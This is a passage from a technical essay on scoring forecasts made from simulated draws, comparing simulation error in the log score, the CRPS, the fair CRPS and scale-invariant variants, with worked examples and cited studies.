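Between the top row and the fourth, the estimated density at the outcome grows by a factor of about 700, while the CRPS changes by 0.009. A third of simulations have a largest draw outside the range between these two rows. The log scores of the two simulations differ by 6.6, even though the forecast is the same. A forecaster who halves the true spread loses an average of 0.81 per question under the log score, so it would take about eight questions to lose as much from that mistake.

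The kernel log score is too high in about seven simulations out of ten, which makes the forecast look worse than it was. Yet the estimated density at 4, averaged over all simulations, is 64% higher than the true density, because a few simulations have a draw very near 4 and therefore an estimated density many times too large. The average density is thus a poor guide to the result of a single simulation.

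The CRPS has some simulation error, with a standard deviation of about 0.034 across simulations, or 1% of the score. Nearly all of this error arises because the mean of 1,000 draws is not exactly zero. The standard deviation would be the same for an outcome of 10 or 40, because beyond the largest draw the CRPS is the outcome minus a quantity that depends only on the draws.

The kernel estimate adds little error near the middle of the forecast. At an outcome of 0, it gives a log score of about 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the exact value is 0.92. The error is large only for outcomes in the tail, where reducing it takes very many draws. With 100,000 draws, the log score at an outcome of 4 would still have a simulation error of about 0.4.

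### Averaging densities over parameter draws

The mixture-of-parameters estimate avoids the bandwidth. The density that it gives to the outcome, $\hat f_m(y)$, equals the exact density $f_0(y)$ on average over simulations. Its logarithm does not have the right average, because the logarithm falls further when the density is a given amount too low than it rises when the density is the same amount too high. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, give the size of the bias to second order:

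$$\mathbb E\big[-\ln\hat f_m(y)\big]\approx-\ln f_0(y)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f_m(y)\big)}{2f_0(y)^2}.$$

Simulation error makes the log score too high on average, by half the square of the density's relative error. The random error is larger than this bias, because the standard deviation of the log score is roughly the relative error itself. If the density is typically 10% off, the log score varies by about 0.1 and its bias is 0.005.

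For normal models Gustafsson and Villani work out the relative error exactly. Their formula becomes simple for a standard normal forecast of a single quantity. Let $r$ be the share of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the parameters, with the rest coming from the spread that the model would have even if the parameters were known. With $m$ independent parameter draws,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f_m(y)\big)}{f_0(y)^2}=\frac1m\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r\,y^2}{1+r}\right)-1\right].$$

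The simulation error grows exponentially with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre, because far from the centre nearly all of the density comes from the few parameter draws whose distributions reach the outcome. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of the log score with 1,000 parameter draws.

| Share of variance from the parameters | Outcome 0 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 4 |
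|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.09 | over 1 |

If 20% of the variance comes from the parameters, the mixture-of-parameters estimate gives a log score of $8.92\pm0.12$ for the outcome of 4, whereas the kernel estimates ranged from 6.7 to 13.3. If 80% of the variance comes from the parameters, the relative error is too large for the second-order approximation to hold, and the log score is unreliable again.

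The same formula explains why the kernel estimate does badly. Like the mixture-of-parameters estimate, it is an average of normal densities, but they are centred on simulated outcomes. In the example, the width of these densities accounts for only about 7% of the variance of the smoothed distribution, and the spread of their centres accounts for the other 93%. The kernel estimate is therefore like a mixture-of-parameters estimate for a model in which almost all of the uncertainty is about the parameters.

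Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, derive the same bias for models tested on held-out data, and they advise against estimating it from the draws and subtracting it. The formula for the bias is accurate only when the bias is small, and the estimate has simulation error of its own. The most serious problem is that the formula gives too small a bias when a few draws dominate the average. The draws that would supply most of the density are rare, so a typical simulation doesn't contain them. The densities in that simulation are then similar to each other, and their small standard deviation makes the error look small when it is large.

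### The theorems and their conditions

Krüger and colleagues prove consistency results for several pairings of score and construction. All assume that the chain of parameter draws is stationary and ergodic, with the posterior as its long-run distribution. Stationary means the distribution of the draws doesn't change along the chain, and ergodic means averages over a long enough chain converge to averages over the posterior. Independent draws satisfy both conditions. The results in the table are numbered as in the published paper, but the kernel result is Theorem 4 in the 2019 preprint.

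| Theorem | Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mixture-of-parameters estimate is consistent for the CRPS | $F_0$ has a finite mean |
| 2 | The mixture-of-parameters estimate is consistent for the log score | $F_0$ lies within a bounded interval and has a continuous, strictly positive density there; every $f_c(\cdot\mid\theta)$ is continuous |
| 3 | The empirical CDF is consistent for the CRPS | $F_0$ has a finite mean |
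| 4 | For any $m$, the expected CRPS divergence of the mixture-of-parameters estimate is no larger than that of the empirical CDF | $F_0$ has a finite mean |
| 5 | The kernel density estimate is consistent for the log score | Those of Theorem 2, plus conditions on the kernel, the bandwidth and the dependence between draws |

The CRPS is finite only for forecasts with a finite mean, and Theorems 1 and 3 cover all of them. A forecast of a date that leaves some probability for "never" doesn't have a finite mean, so the theorems don't apply to it.

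Theorem 4 holds because, if we fix the parameter draws and average the empirical CDF over the outcomes they could have produced, we get the mixture-of-parameters estimate. The two estimates therefore have the same mean, and simulating the outcomes only adds variance.

The proofs show why the log score needs extra conditions. For the CRPS, Krüger and colleagues cut the number line at $-N$ and $N$. Between the cuts, the approximate CDF converges to the exact one at every threshold. Outside them, the area between the two CDFs is eventually at most twice the average amount by which a draw overshoots $N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows if the mean is finite. For the log score, they need the ratio $\hat f_m(z)/f_0(z)$ to approach 1 everywhere at once. This is manageable if $f_0$ stays above some positive value on a bounded interval, because a small error in the density is then a small error in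 the ratio. On the whole number line, $f_0$ comes arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny error in the density can change the ratio a great deal.

The conditions for kernel estimates come from a 2008 paper by Hansen and are hard to check in practice. A suitable bandwidth depends on how strongly the draws depend on each other, which the scorer usually doesn't know. Krüger and colleagues quote the statistician Larry Wasserman's view that Kullback-Leibler divergence is "usually not an appropriate loss function in smoothing problems".

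If both distributions lie within an interval of length $l$, the CRPS divergence is at most $l\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{LogS}}/2}$, so a construction that is consistent for the log score is also consistent for the CRPS. The reverse is false, as the forecast with no probability above 3 showed.

### Does the log score itself cause the problem?

The theorems' conditions are sufficient for consistency, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so the theorems don't prove that the log score is fragile. Krüger and colleagues believe that the mixture-of-parameters estimate is consistent for the log score under weaker conditions, and say that Theorem 2 is the strongest result they could prove. They also say that the restriction to a bounded interval may not be severe, since software often cuts off the extreme tails. In their simulations, where the forecast distribution had no bounds, the mixture-of-parameters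 estimate came very close to the exact distribution under both scores.

The conditions can't be dropped, however, because even the best construction needs some limit on the tails of $F_0$. The t distribution with two degrees of freedom is again a counterexample. A Bayesian model with normal errors of unknown size can produce this forecast, but any finite number of parameter draws gives a finite mixture of normal distributions. The mixture's tails are far thinner than the t distribution's, so the log score divergence is infinite for every $m$.

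Gustafsson and Villani found the same problem in ordinary economic data. They fitted a model with normal errors to US growth, inflation and interest rates, and used the total log score of its forecasts for 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019 to choose its shrinkage setting, which controls how far the data can move the model's coefficients from their prior values. They estimated the forecast density for each quarter by averaging over 5,000 parameter draws. Five repetitions that differed only in their random numbers gave settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. When they computed the total by a method that doesn't average densities at each outcome, the five repetitions gave 0.50 once and 0.55 four times.

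Much of the variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when the interest rate fell far below the model's forecast. Even with 20,000 draws, the log score for this one quarter could differ by 4 or 5 between simulations. Gustafsson and Villani then replaced the normal errors with t-distributed errors, which have longer tails. The new model gave the 1980 outcome a reasonable density, and the average became stable with the same kind of simulation. The mixture-of-parameters estimate is therefore reliable under the log score as long as outcomes don't fall where the model's density is almost zero.

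That proviso also limits what consistency guarantees. The divergence averages over outcomes drawn from $F_0$, and a standard normal forecast almost never produces a value as large as 4. If outcomes land in the forecast's tails more often than it implies, the simulation error in the log score will be larger than the divergence suggests. The limit on the CRPS error holds for every outcome, so it doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

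The CRPS can also be inaccurate if the scorer uses a poor method to turn the draws into a distribution. Suppose a forecast is uniform over an interval, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer fits a normal distribution to its draws. As the number of draws grows, the CRPS divergence settles at 0.006, and the empirical CDF has a smaller divergence with only 100 draws. And the log score has no simulation error if the forecaster can supply an exact formula for the density $f_0$.

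## How large the error is in practice and how to reduce it

The worked example used an extreme outcome. *Probabilistic Forecasting and Comparative Model Assessment Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper with the consistency theorems, measures the error in more ordinary conditions by simulating draws from a forecast distribution that is known exactly.

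### A simulation with a known answer

In the simulation by Krüger and colleagues, each parameter draw is a standard deviation, and each outcome draw comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and that standard deviation. Successive parameter draws are correlated, as in real MCMC output. The average of these normal distributions over the chain's long-run distribution is a Student's t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom and a variance of 2. Its tails are slightly longer than a normal distribution's, which they considered realistic for quantities such as economic growth.

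The study generated the chain 1,000 times, built all four constructions from samples of various sizes, and computed each one's score divergence from the exact distribution. The mixture-of-parameters estimate's divergences were close to zero under both scores and varied little between repetitions. The kernel estimate was about as good as the empirical CDF under the CRPS, but its log score divergence varied a great deal between repetitions, even with large samples. The fitted normal stopped improving with larger samples because the forecast distribution was not normal. Chains with more or less correlation, and a forecast with thinner tails, gave similar results.

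Under the log score, the mixture had a lower median divergence with 50 parameter draws than the kernel estimate had with 20,000 outcome draws. Under the CRPS, the mixture needed 150 parameter draws to do better than the same kernel estimate.

The design favours the mixture, though. All the normals have the same centre and differ only in width, so a few parameter draws cover most of the range of outcomes. When a model's growth rate is uncertain, the normals have different centres and the mixture needs many more draws.

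With 20,000 draws, the average loss is also small for every construction except the fitted normal. By the $1/m$ formula, the empirical CDF loses about 0.00004 on an expected CRPS of 0.79. By a rough calculation, the kernel estimate loses 0.001 to 0.002 under the log score, while a forecaster who reports half the true spread loses 0.81. The kernel estimate's error matters when there are fewer draws or when the outcome lands in the forecast's tail.

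An example in Jordan and colleagues' guide to scoringRules shows roughly how large the error is on single questions with unsurprising outcomes. It uses 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. The table compares the scores computed from these draws with the exact scores.

| Outcome | CRPS, exact | CRPS, from draws | Log score, exact | Log score, from draws |
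|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.214 | 1.216 | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.710 | 2.02 | 2.04 |

The largest log score error was 0.05, which means the kernel density estimate was about 5% too low. An error of that size is enough to reverse the order of two forecasters with nearly equal scores, but not to hide a serious forecasting mistake.

### Forecasts of US economic growth

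Nobody knows the exact distribution of a real Bayesian forecast, so the divergence can't be computed. Krüger and colleagues instead repeated a forecasting exercise with different random seeds and looked at how much the scores changed.

They forecast quarterly US GDP growth one quarter ahead, for the 74 quarters from the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2014. Their model predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, with random errors that switch between a calm and a volatile state. For each quarter, they ran 16 separate chains, discarded the first 10,000 iterations of each and kept the next 40,000. They then averaged each chain's scores over the 74 quarters. Without simulation error, the 16 averages would be identical.

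The mixture's averages varied least between chains, for both scores and at every sample size, and they also tended to be the lowest. The kernel estimate's averages differed substantially between chains when the samples were small, so averaging over 74 questions did not remove its error. Under the CRPS, the empirical CDF did better than the kernel estimate. According to the scoringRules manual on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages, the function `run_casestudy` reruns the exercise.

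Krüger and colleagues also used the GDP forecasts to test the faster method they recommend for the mixture's CRPS, computing the area numerically. With 40,000 draws, the exact formula took about two minutes and the numerical method less than 1.5 seconds. In 2,368 comparisons, the two answers always differed by less than a millionth.

### Fair scores for small numbers of draws

Generating thousands of draws is impractical for many forecasters. A weather service may run its model only a few dozen times, and a forecaster that uses a language model needs at least one model call for each additional draw. With so few draws, the sample CRPS's bias towards overconfidence is no longer negligible.

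Other scores computed from draws have the same fault. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* illustrates it with the Brier score and an event that has a 25% chance of happening. The forecaster submits yes/no draws, and the share of yes draws serves as the forecast probability. With two draws, the forecaster gets the best expected score if every draw is a no. With four draws, the best probability of a yes on each draw is 17%, and with eight it is 21%.

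Ferro calls a scoring rule fair if, averaged over both the draws and the outcome, it gives the best score to draws from the outcome's true distribution. The fair version of the CRPS divides the sum of distances between draws by $m(m-1)$ instead of $m^2$. The sum includes $m$ zeros, one for each draw's distance from itself, and the ordinary formula makes the average distance too small by counting them. For the five draws in the earlier example, the average distance rises from 76/25 = 3.04 to 76/20 = 3.80, so the CRPS falls from 0.88 to 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.50.

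The fair CRPS estimates the score of the distribution that the draws came from, while the ordinary CRPS scores the draws themselves. The Python package scoringrules uses the ordinary version by default because someone making a decision has only the draws. The fair version is better for comparing two forecasting models with different numbers of draws.

However, if every draw but one equals the outcome, the fair CRPS is zero no matter how far away the last draw is. With an outcome of 4, four draws at 4 and one at 9 get the same fair score as five draws at 4, although the ordinary score of the first set is 0.20. Ferro shows that fair scores for yes/no events must have a similar property. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks an event unlikely could gain by submitting draws in which it never happens.

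The fair version also removes only the average error. In the worked example with an outcome of 4, the average error is far smaller than the variation between simulations.

### Why the correction fails for dependent draws

The correction assumes that the draws are independent. Neighbouring draws in an MCMC chain tend to be alike, which also makes the average distance between draws too small, and changing the divisor doesn't correct this. Suppose 10,000 correlated draws carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the forecast is right, the ordinary CRPS is on average 0.1% too high, and the fair CRPS is still 0.09% too high. Krüger and colleagues think that fair scores are of little use for MCMC output, because extra draws are easy to produce and independence is "thoroughly violated".

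Dependence does more harm when there are few draws. Roberts, the ECMWF scientist whose 2026 paper warns that the ordinary CRPS rewards overconfidence, works out a case in which the original forecast is already right. An adjustment then shifts the draws' mean and scales their distances from it to get the best expected fair CRPS. This makes the draws dependent, because each now depends on the mean of them all. With three draws, the best adjustment multiplies the distances by 2.37. The expected fair CRPS is then 0.446, while the true distribution would score 0.564, so a badly overspread forecast appears to beat a perfect one. The best factor falls to 1.23 with ten draws and 1.02 with 100.

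Roberts found the same problem in ECMWF's forecasts of weekly temperatures. A neural network was trained to minimise the fair CRPS with nine draws per forecast, and it adjusted each draw using information from the others. Its forecasts of departures from the usual temperature seemed better than the unadjusted ones in weeks two to six when scored with nine draws, but worse when scored with 100. A second network, which adjusted each draw separately, gave much the same results with nine draws as with 100. Someone who simulates AI progress could create similar dependence between runs by shifting them all so that their average matches a recent measurement.

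### What recent studies do

Three recent weather studies use the fair CRPS. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) pools 17 draws from each of three machine-learning models and uses the fair score to compare the result with forecasts that have a different number of draws. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) uses it for forecasts several weeks ahead. The main score in *DIAL* (2026) is a mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS, which would be 0.52 for the five draws above. Because of the 5% ordinary share, a set of draws with one stray value no longer gets a perfect score.

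*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) makes 64 draws from two networks trained separately to minimise the CRPS. If the 64 draws were independent, a correct forecast's ordinary CRPS would be only 1.6% too high, so the choice between the ordinary and the fair version makes little difference unless the competing forecasts are very close.

The number of draws can also affect comparisons between versions of a single model. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) uses the energy score, an extension of the CRPS to several quantities, and reports that scores kept improving up to 256 draws. Part of that improvement comes from the penalty for a finite sample, which shrinks as draws are added. The paper states that its authors knew of no fair version for several quantities, but the divisor $m(m-1)$ also makes the energy score fair if the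 draws are independent.

Language-model forecasters can be expensive to test even without repeated draws. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used more than 312,000 model calls to compare forecasting methods on a benchmark of 190 data series. It reports mean absolute scaled error, which rates a single predicted value. Ten independent draws per forecast would give a distribution to score, but the ordinary CRPS of a correct forecast would then be 10% too high on average, so the fair version is worth using.

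### Checking a score computed from draws

A scorer can run a few checks to see whether simulation error could change a comparison. The first is to rerun each forecaster's simulation about ten times with new random seeds and compute the mean score over all the questions each time. For MCMC, each rerun should be a separate chain, as in the GDP exercise. If the forecaster can't rerun the simulation but the draws are independent, the scorer can split them into ten batches. The CRPS of the full set then varies roughly a third as much as the CRPS of a batch. This simple rule doesn't work for the log score of a kernel estimate, because the estimate's error in the tails shrinks much more slowly as the number of draws grows.

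The scorer should then compare this variation with the gap between forecasters. If one forecaster leads by 0.05 on average, but the lead changes by about 0.1 from one rerun to the next, there are too few draws to rank them reliably. A single surprising outcome can cause this much variation. In the worked example, two simulations of the same forecast gave log scores that differed by 6.6, which would shift a mean over 50 questions by 0.13. More draws reduce this error, but not the error from having few resolved questions.

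Halving and doubling the bandwidth is also a useful check on a log score from a kernel estimate. In the worked example, the simulation with a largest draw of 3.0 gave a log score of 13.3 for the outcome of 4. Halving the bandwidth raises the score above 30, and doubling it lowers the score to about 8. If the outcome had been in the middle of the forecast, the same changes would have moved the score by about 0.1 or less.

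Reruns can give similar scores that are all wrong if the draws that matter most are too rare to appear in any of them, so the scorer should count the draws that lie beyond the outcome, on the side away from the centre. With $k$ independent draws there, the count has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt k$, which is 10% for 100 draws and about 30% for ten. If there are none, the kernel log score depends mostly on the bandwidth and the position of the nearest draw. In the worked example, 97% of simulations have no draw above 4. For a mixture-of-parameters estimate, the scorer can check whether a few parameter draws, such as ten out of 1,000, supply most of the density at the outcome, because the score then depends mainly on those few.

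A forecaster whose log score fails these checks can supply parameter draws for a mixture, or more outcome draws. Thinning usually makes the problem worse. About one in four of the studies that Krüger and colleagues surveyed reported thinning their draws, keeping anything from every second draw to every hundredth. Krüger and colleagues tested thinning on their simulated t distribution by comparing 4,000 consecutive draws, every tenth draw of 40,000, and all 40,000.

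The thinned set usually did slightly better than the 4,000 consecutive draws, because its draws were less correlated. The gain was large only for the mixture-of-parameters estimate with a highly correlated chain. But using all 40,000 draws was always better than thinning. The difference was modest for the mixture. It was very large for the kernel estimate and the empirical CDF, because each outcome draw contains fresh randomness even when its parameters closely resemble the previous ones. Thinning therefore makes sense only when the full set is too large to store or too slow to score. Independent runs, like those of METR's model, have no correlation to remove, so thinning them only discards information.

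## What is lost by dropping the log score

Switching from the log score to the CRPS removes most of the simulation error in the tails. But the log score has several properties that the CRPS lacks, and its supporters think these properties justify the extra draws.

### The case for the log score

Supporters see the log score's locality as a strength, because no observation tests the probabilities a forecast gave to values that didn't occur. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) connects the log score to the likelihood principle, the view that data bear on a hypothesis only through the probability the hypothesis gave them.

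Log score totals also have an interpretation that CRPS totals lack. If a forecaster predicts this quarter's value, sees the result, and then predicts next quarter's, the two log scores sum to the log score of a single joint forecast of both quarters. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the densities they gave to the whole record. If we thought both equally credible at the start and one now leads by 3, we should favour that one by about 20 to 1.

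The gap in log score also measures how fast one forecaster could win money from another. Suppose forecaster B sells tickets on ranges of outcomes. Each ticket pays $1 if the outcome falls in its range, and its price is B's probability for that range. Forecaster A splits a stake across all the tickets in proportion to A's own probabilities, which makes the stake grow fastest in the long run if A is right. If the outcome lands in a range to which A gave 30% and B gave 15%, A's stake doubles. The logarithm of the growth is B's log score minus A's. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets differences in mean log score this way. A forecaster who reports half the true spread loses an average of 0.81 per question, so an opponent who reports the true spread could multiply a stake by about 2.2 per question by betting against that forecaster.

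Supporters also value the log score's harsh penalty for confident mistakes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who raises a probability from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the loss would be only 0.018.

The same difference appears with continuous quantities. Suppose one forecast of the log time horizon is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A hedged forecast gives that distribution 95% of the weight and puts the other 5% on a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4, to allow for surprises.

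| Outcome | Log score, unhedged | Log score, hedged | CRPS, unhedged | CRPS, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (32 hours) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 10 (1,024 hours) | 13.42 | 6.08 | 4.44 | 4.35 |

The hedged forecast gave the surprising outcome about 1,500 times as much density, yet its CRPS is only 2% better. If these were the only two possible outcomes, hedging would improve the expected log score whenever the surprise had more than about one chance in 190, but it would improve the expected CRPS only if the surprise had more than one chance in eight.

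Finally, differences in log score between forecasters stay the same when we change the quantity's units. A density per hour equals the density per doubling divided by the number of hours in a doubling at that point. For an outcome of 40 hours this divisor is 27.7, so moving from doublings to hours adds $\ln 27.7=3.32$ to every forecaster's log score. This term depends only on the outcome, so it cancels when we compare forecasters. Bosse and colleagues note that the same holds for any strictly increasing transformation, so the comparison doesn't require choosing a scale.

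This holds for an exact density but not for a kernel estimate. In the earlier example with five draws and an outcome of 16 hours, smoothing the draws in doublings gave a log score of 2.18. Smoothing them in hours with the same bandwidth rule and then converting the density to doublings gives 1.82.

### Metaculus's reasons for keeping it

Metaculus considered alternatives when it overhauled its scoring around the end of 2023, but kept the log score. One reason was that Metaculus wants good forecasts of consequential tail events, and the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

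For continuous questions, Metaculus also looked at rules that use the whole distribution. These rules reward putting probability near the outcome, and many users in its survey found it counterintuitive that the log score doesn't. But they are a little more complex, and many users found them unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Survey responses were fairly evenly split, so Metaculus stayed with the log score.

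Metaculus can score forecasts without simulation error because its forecasters submit a density. Scoring from draws alone introduces simulation error, which is largest for the tail events that Metaculus cares about.

### How the CRPS depends on units

Suppose a time horizon turns out to be 40 hours, and one forecaster said 10 hours and another said 100. Measured in hours, the CRPS is 30 for the low forecast and 60 for the high one, so the low forecast is better. Measured in doublings, the CRPS is 2 for the low forecast and 1.32 for the high one, which reverses the ranking.

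The choice of units also affects an average over several questions. Under the CRPS, a forecaster whose mean is off by one standard deviation loses 0.27 on a question where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.027 where it is 0.1. Under the log score, the loss is 0.50 in both cases. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that a model with better forecasts of the more uncertain quantity therefore tends to get the better average CRPS, even if its forecasts of the other quantity are much worse.

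Their most practical example predicts how many pedestrians walk along each of 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments cuts the average CRPS in half. They don't think it is always wrong for the largest counts to dominate the average. With disease cases counted by county, for example, this gives each person about the same weight.

Scorers often divide a forecaster's average score by that of a baseline forecast to remove the units. Bolin and Wallin point out that the resulting "skill score" is generally improper, although Bosse and colleagues consider the practice mostly unproblematic.

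### Scoring on a log scale

The simplest remedy is to take logarithms of the draws and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The score then measures relative error. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate.

Suppose the longest time horizon is 5 hours today and doubles three times over the next year, to 40 hours. A forecaster who expected two doublings would have predicted 20 hours, and one who expected four would have predicted 80. Both were off by one doubling, so each scores 1 on the log scale. In hours, the higher forecast scores 40 and the lower one 20, so scoring in hours penalizes overestimating growth by one doubling twice as much as underestimating it by one.

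Bosse and colleagues tested how taking logs affected the scores of COVID-19 case and death forecasts, which seven models had submitted for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, scores were about 7.5 times as large when the median forecast was ten times as large. After the log transformation, the size of the forecast made little difference to the score. The transformation mostly preserved the ranking of models on individual forecasts but noticeably changed their ranking by average score. The original scale penalized models most for overshooting when an epidemic peaked, while the log scale penalized them much more for failing to predict a rise from low numbers.

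Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, rather than of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, makes the rule improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true standard deviation on the log scale was 1, a forecaster scored best under such a rule by reporting 0.9. Quantities that can be zero also need a small constant added before the logarithm, and its size affects the ranking. The scorer should fix the scale before the outcomes are known, since a choice made afterwards could favour a particular forecaster.

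### Scale-invariant versions of the CRPS

Bolin and Wallin change the formula instead of the data. In their scaled CRPS, the forecast's own spread becomes the yardstick for its error. With lower scores better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb E|X-y|}{\mathbb E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\ln\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The scaled CRPS is strictly proper, and a scorer can compute it from the same two averages as the CRPS. A forecaster can't gain by exaggerating the spread, because the score's logarithmic term penalizes that. The rule is also locally scale invariant, meaning that a small error of a given size relative to the true spread is penalized equally whether that spread is wide or narrow. In a simulation with changing volatility, the scaled CRPS and the log score were almost equally good at picking the true model over a slightly wrong one, and the CRPS was considerably worse.

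The next table gives each forecaster from the 40-hour example two draws, at half and double their original value.

| Draws | CRPS in hours | CRPS in doublings | Scaled CRPS in hours | Scaled CRPS in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 hours | 23.75 | 1.50 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| 50 and 200 hours | 47.50 | 0.82 | 3.29 | 1.32 |

The scaled CRPS gives the high forecast the better score on both scales. This agreement isn't guaranteed, because the rule is only invariant to multiplication by a constant, such as a change from hours to minutes. The rule also can't score a single-valued forecast, which has no spread to divide by.

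The scaled CRPS is also more sensitive to simulation error than the CRPS. Any error in the estimated spread is multiplied by the distance to the outcome, so the error in the score grows as the outcome gets more extreme. With 1,000 draws from a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 4, the standard deviation across simulations is about 0.07 on a score of 3.6. This is still far smaller than the error of a kernel log score.

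Neither the log score nor the CRPS is robust in Bolin and Wallin's sense, which requires a score to stay bounded however extreme the outcome is. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance. For a Laplace forecast, which has longer tails, both grow in proportion to the distance. The CRPS's simulation error has a limit even though the score itself does not.

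One bad miss can therefore decide a comparison under either rule. In one of their examples, two models forecast two quantities. The first model's forecast of the first quantity is correct and ten times more precise than the second model's. Both models miss the second quantity by more than five standard deviations, but the second model's forecast of it is slightly wider, which reduces the penalty for the miss. As a result, the second model gets a slightly better CRPS and log score, while the first gets a better scaled CRPS.

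Bolin and Wallin propose a robust CRPS that reduces the influence of large misses by counting any distance above a chosen limit as equal to the limit. The rule remains proper, but it isn't scale invariant because the limit is in the units of the data.

### Scores for the tails

A scorer who cares most about extreme outcomes can weight the CRPS towards them:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

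For example, setting $w(z)$ to 1 above 256 hours and 0 below counts only the thresholds above 256 hours. The rule is still proper because it adds up Brier scores with weights fixed in advance. The weights must not depend on the outcome, because a scorer who keeps only the questions that ended in a surprise rewards forecasters who always predict surprises. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends Bolin and Wallin's idea to scores for extremes.

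Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can have very different tails and almost the same expected score. Suppose the true distribution is $G$, and a forecaster reports a mixture with weight $1-\lambda$ on $G$ and weight $\lambda$ on a distribution $H$ with a much longer tail. Far enough out, the mixture's tail is almost entirely due to $H$, however small $\lambda$ is.

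Yet mixing in $H$ barely worsens the forecaster's expected score under either rule. The mixture's density is at least $1-\lambda$ times the true density everywhere, so the expected log score rises by at most $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, or about 0.001 when $\lambda$ is 0.001. The expected CRPS rises by $\lambda^2$ times the divergence between $H$ and $G$, which is a millionth of that divergence for the same $\lambda$.

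The log score does better in the opposite case, where the truth has a long tail and the forecast doesn't, because the expected score can then be infinite. But the average over a finite set of questions reflects this penalty only after an extreme outcome has occurred. Even the log score barely penalises tails that are too long.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens Brehmer and Strokorb's result and argues that there is no benefit in using proper scoring rules to decide whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. It proposes instead to check directly whether outcomes beyond a high threshold are as frequent and as large as the forecasts implied.

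### Putting a floor under the log score

Many who use the log score limit how bad a score can get. Metaculus, for example, rescales each question's range to length 1 and adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast before taking the logarithm. It describes the resulting rule as proper, but whether that is right depends on what we count as the forecaster's report.

Write $\varepsilon$ for the added density and $f$ for the density that the forecaster submits. The sum $f+\varepsilon$ contains a total probability of $1+\varepsilon$, so dividing by that gives an ordinary density, $\tilde f=(f+\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. The floored score is the log score of $\tilde f$ minus a constant. A forecaster who believes $g$ therefore does best when $\tilde f=g$, which means submitting

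$$f=(1+\varepsilon)\,g-\varepsilon.$$

If the report is the curve after Metaculus has added the uniform density, the rule is proper for any belief with a density of at least 0.0099 everywhere in the range. If the report is the curve before the addition, the rule is improper, and forecasters gain by reporting slightly less in the tails than they believe. A forecaster does best to submit a density of 0.091 where they believe it is 0.1, and 0.0102 where they believe it is 0.02. Where they believe it is below 0.0099, the best report is zero.

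The best report stays close to the forecaster's belief. As long as the belief stays above 0.0099, the best report moves at most 1% of the probability. Suppose a question covers log time horizons from 0 to 10, and a forecaster believes in a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The best report puts no probability below about 1.5 or above about 8.5, though the forecaster believes there is a 0.05% chance that the outcome falls in one of those two ranges. The forecaster's expected gain from misreporting is less than 0.001 per question.

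The floor's effect on simulation error is much larger. In the worked example with an outcome of 4, the kernel log scores of two simulations differed by 6.6. If we put that forecast on this range and add the floor, the two simulations score 4.60 and 3.80, a difference of 0.80, and the exact forecast scores 4.48. Someone who must compute a log score from outcome draws can thus remove most of the simulation error with a floor.

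The floor removes the severe penalties that supporters of the log score wanted. No floored score can be worse than 4.61. If one forecast gave the outcome a density of one in 10,000 and another gave it one in a million, their floored scores differ by only 0.01, compared with 4.6 without the floor. The floored score also depends on the scale over which the added probability is spread evenly. If a range runs from 1 to 1,024 hours, a uniform density over hours puts half of the added probability above 512 hours, while a uniform density over doublings puts a tenth of it there.

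Metaculus scores outcomes outside a question's range differently, as yes/no events, which matters most for dates that may never arrive.

### What epidemic forecasters did

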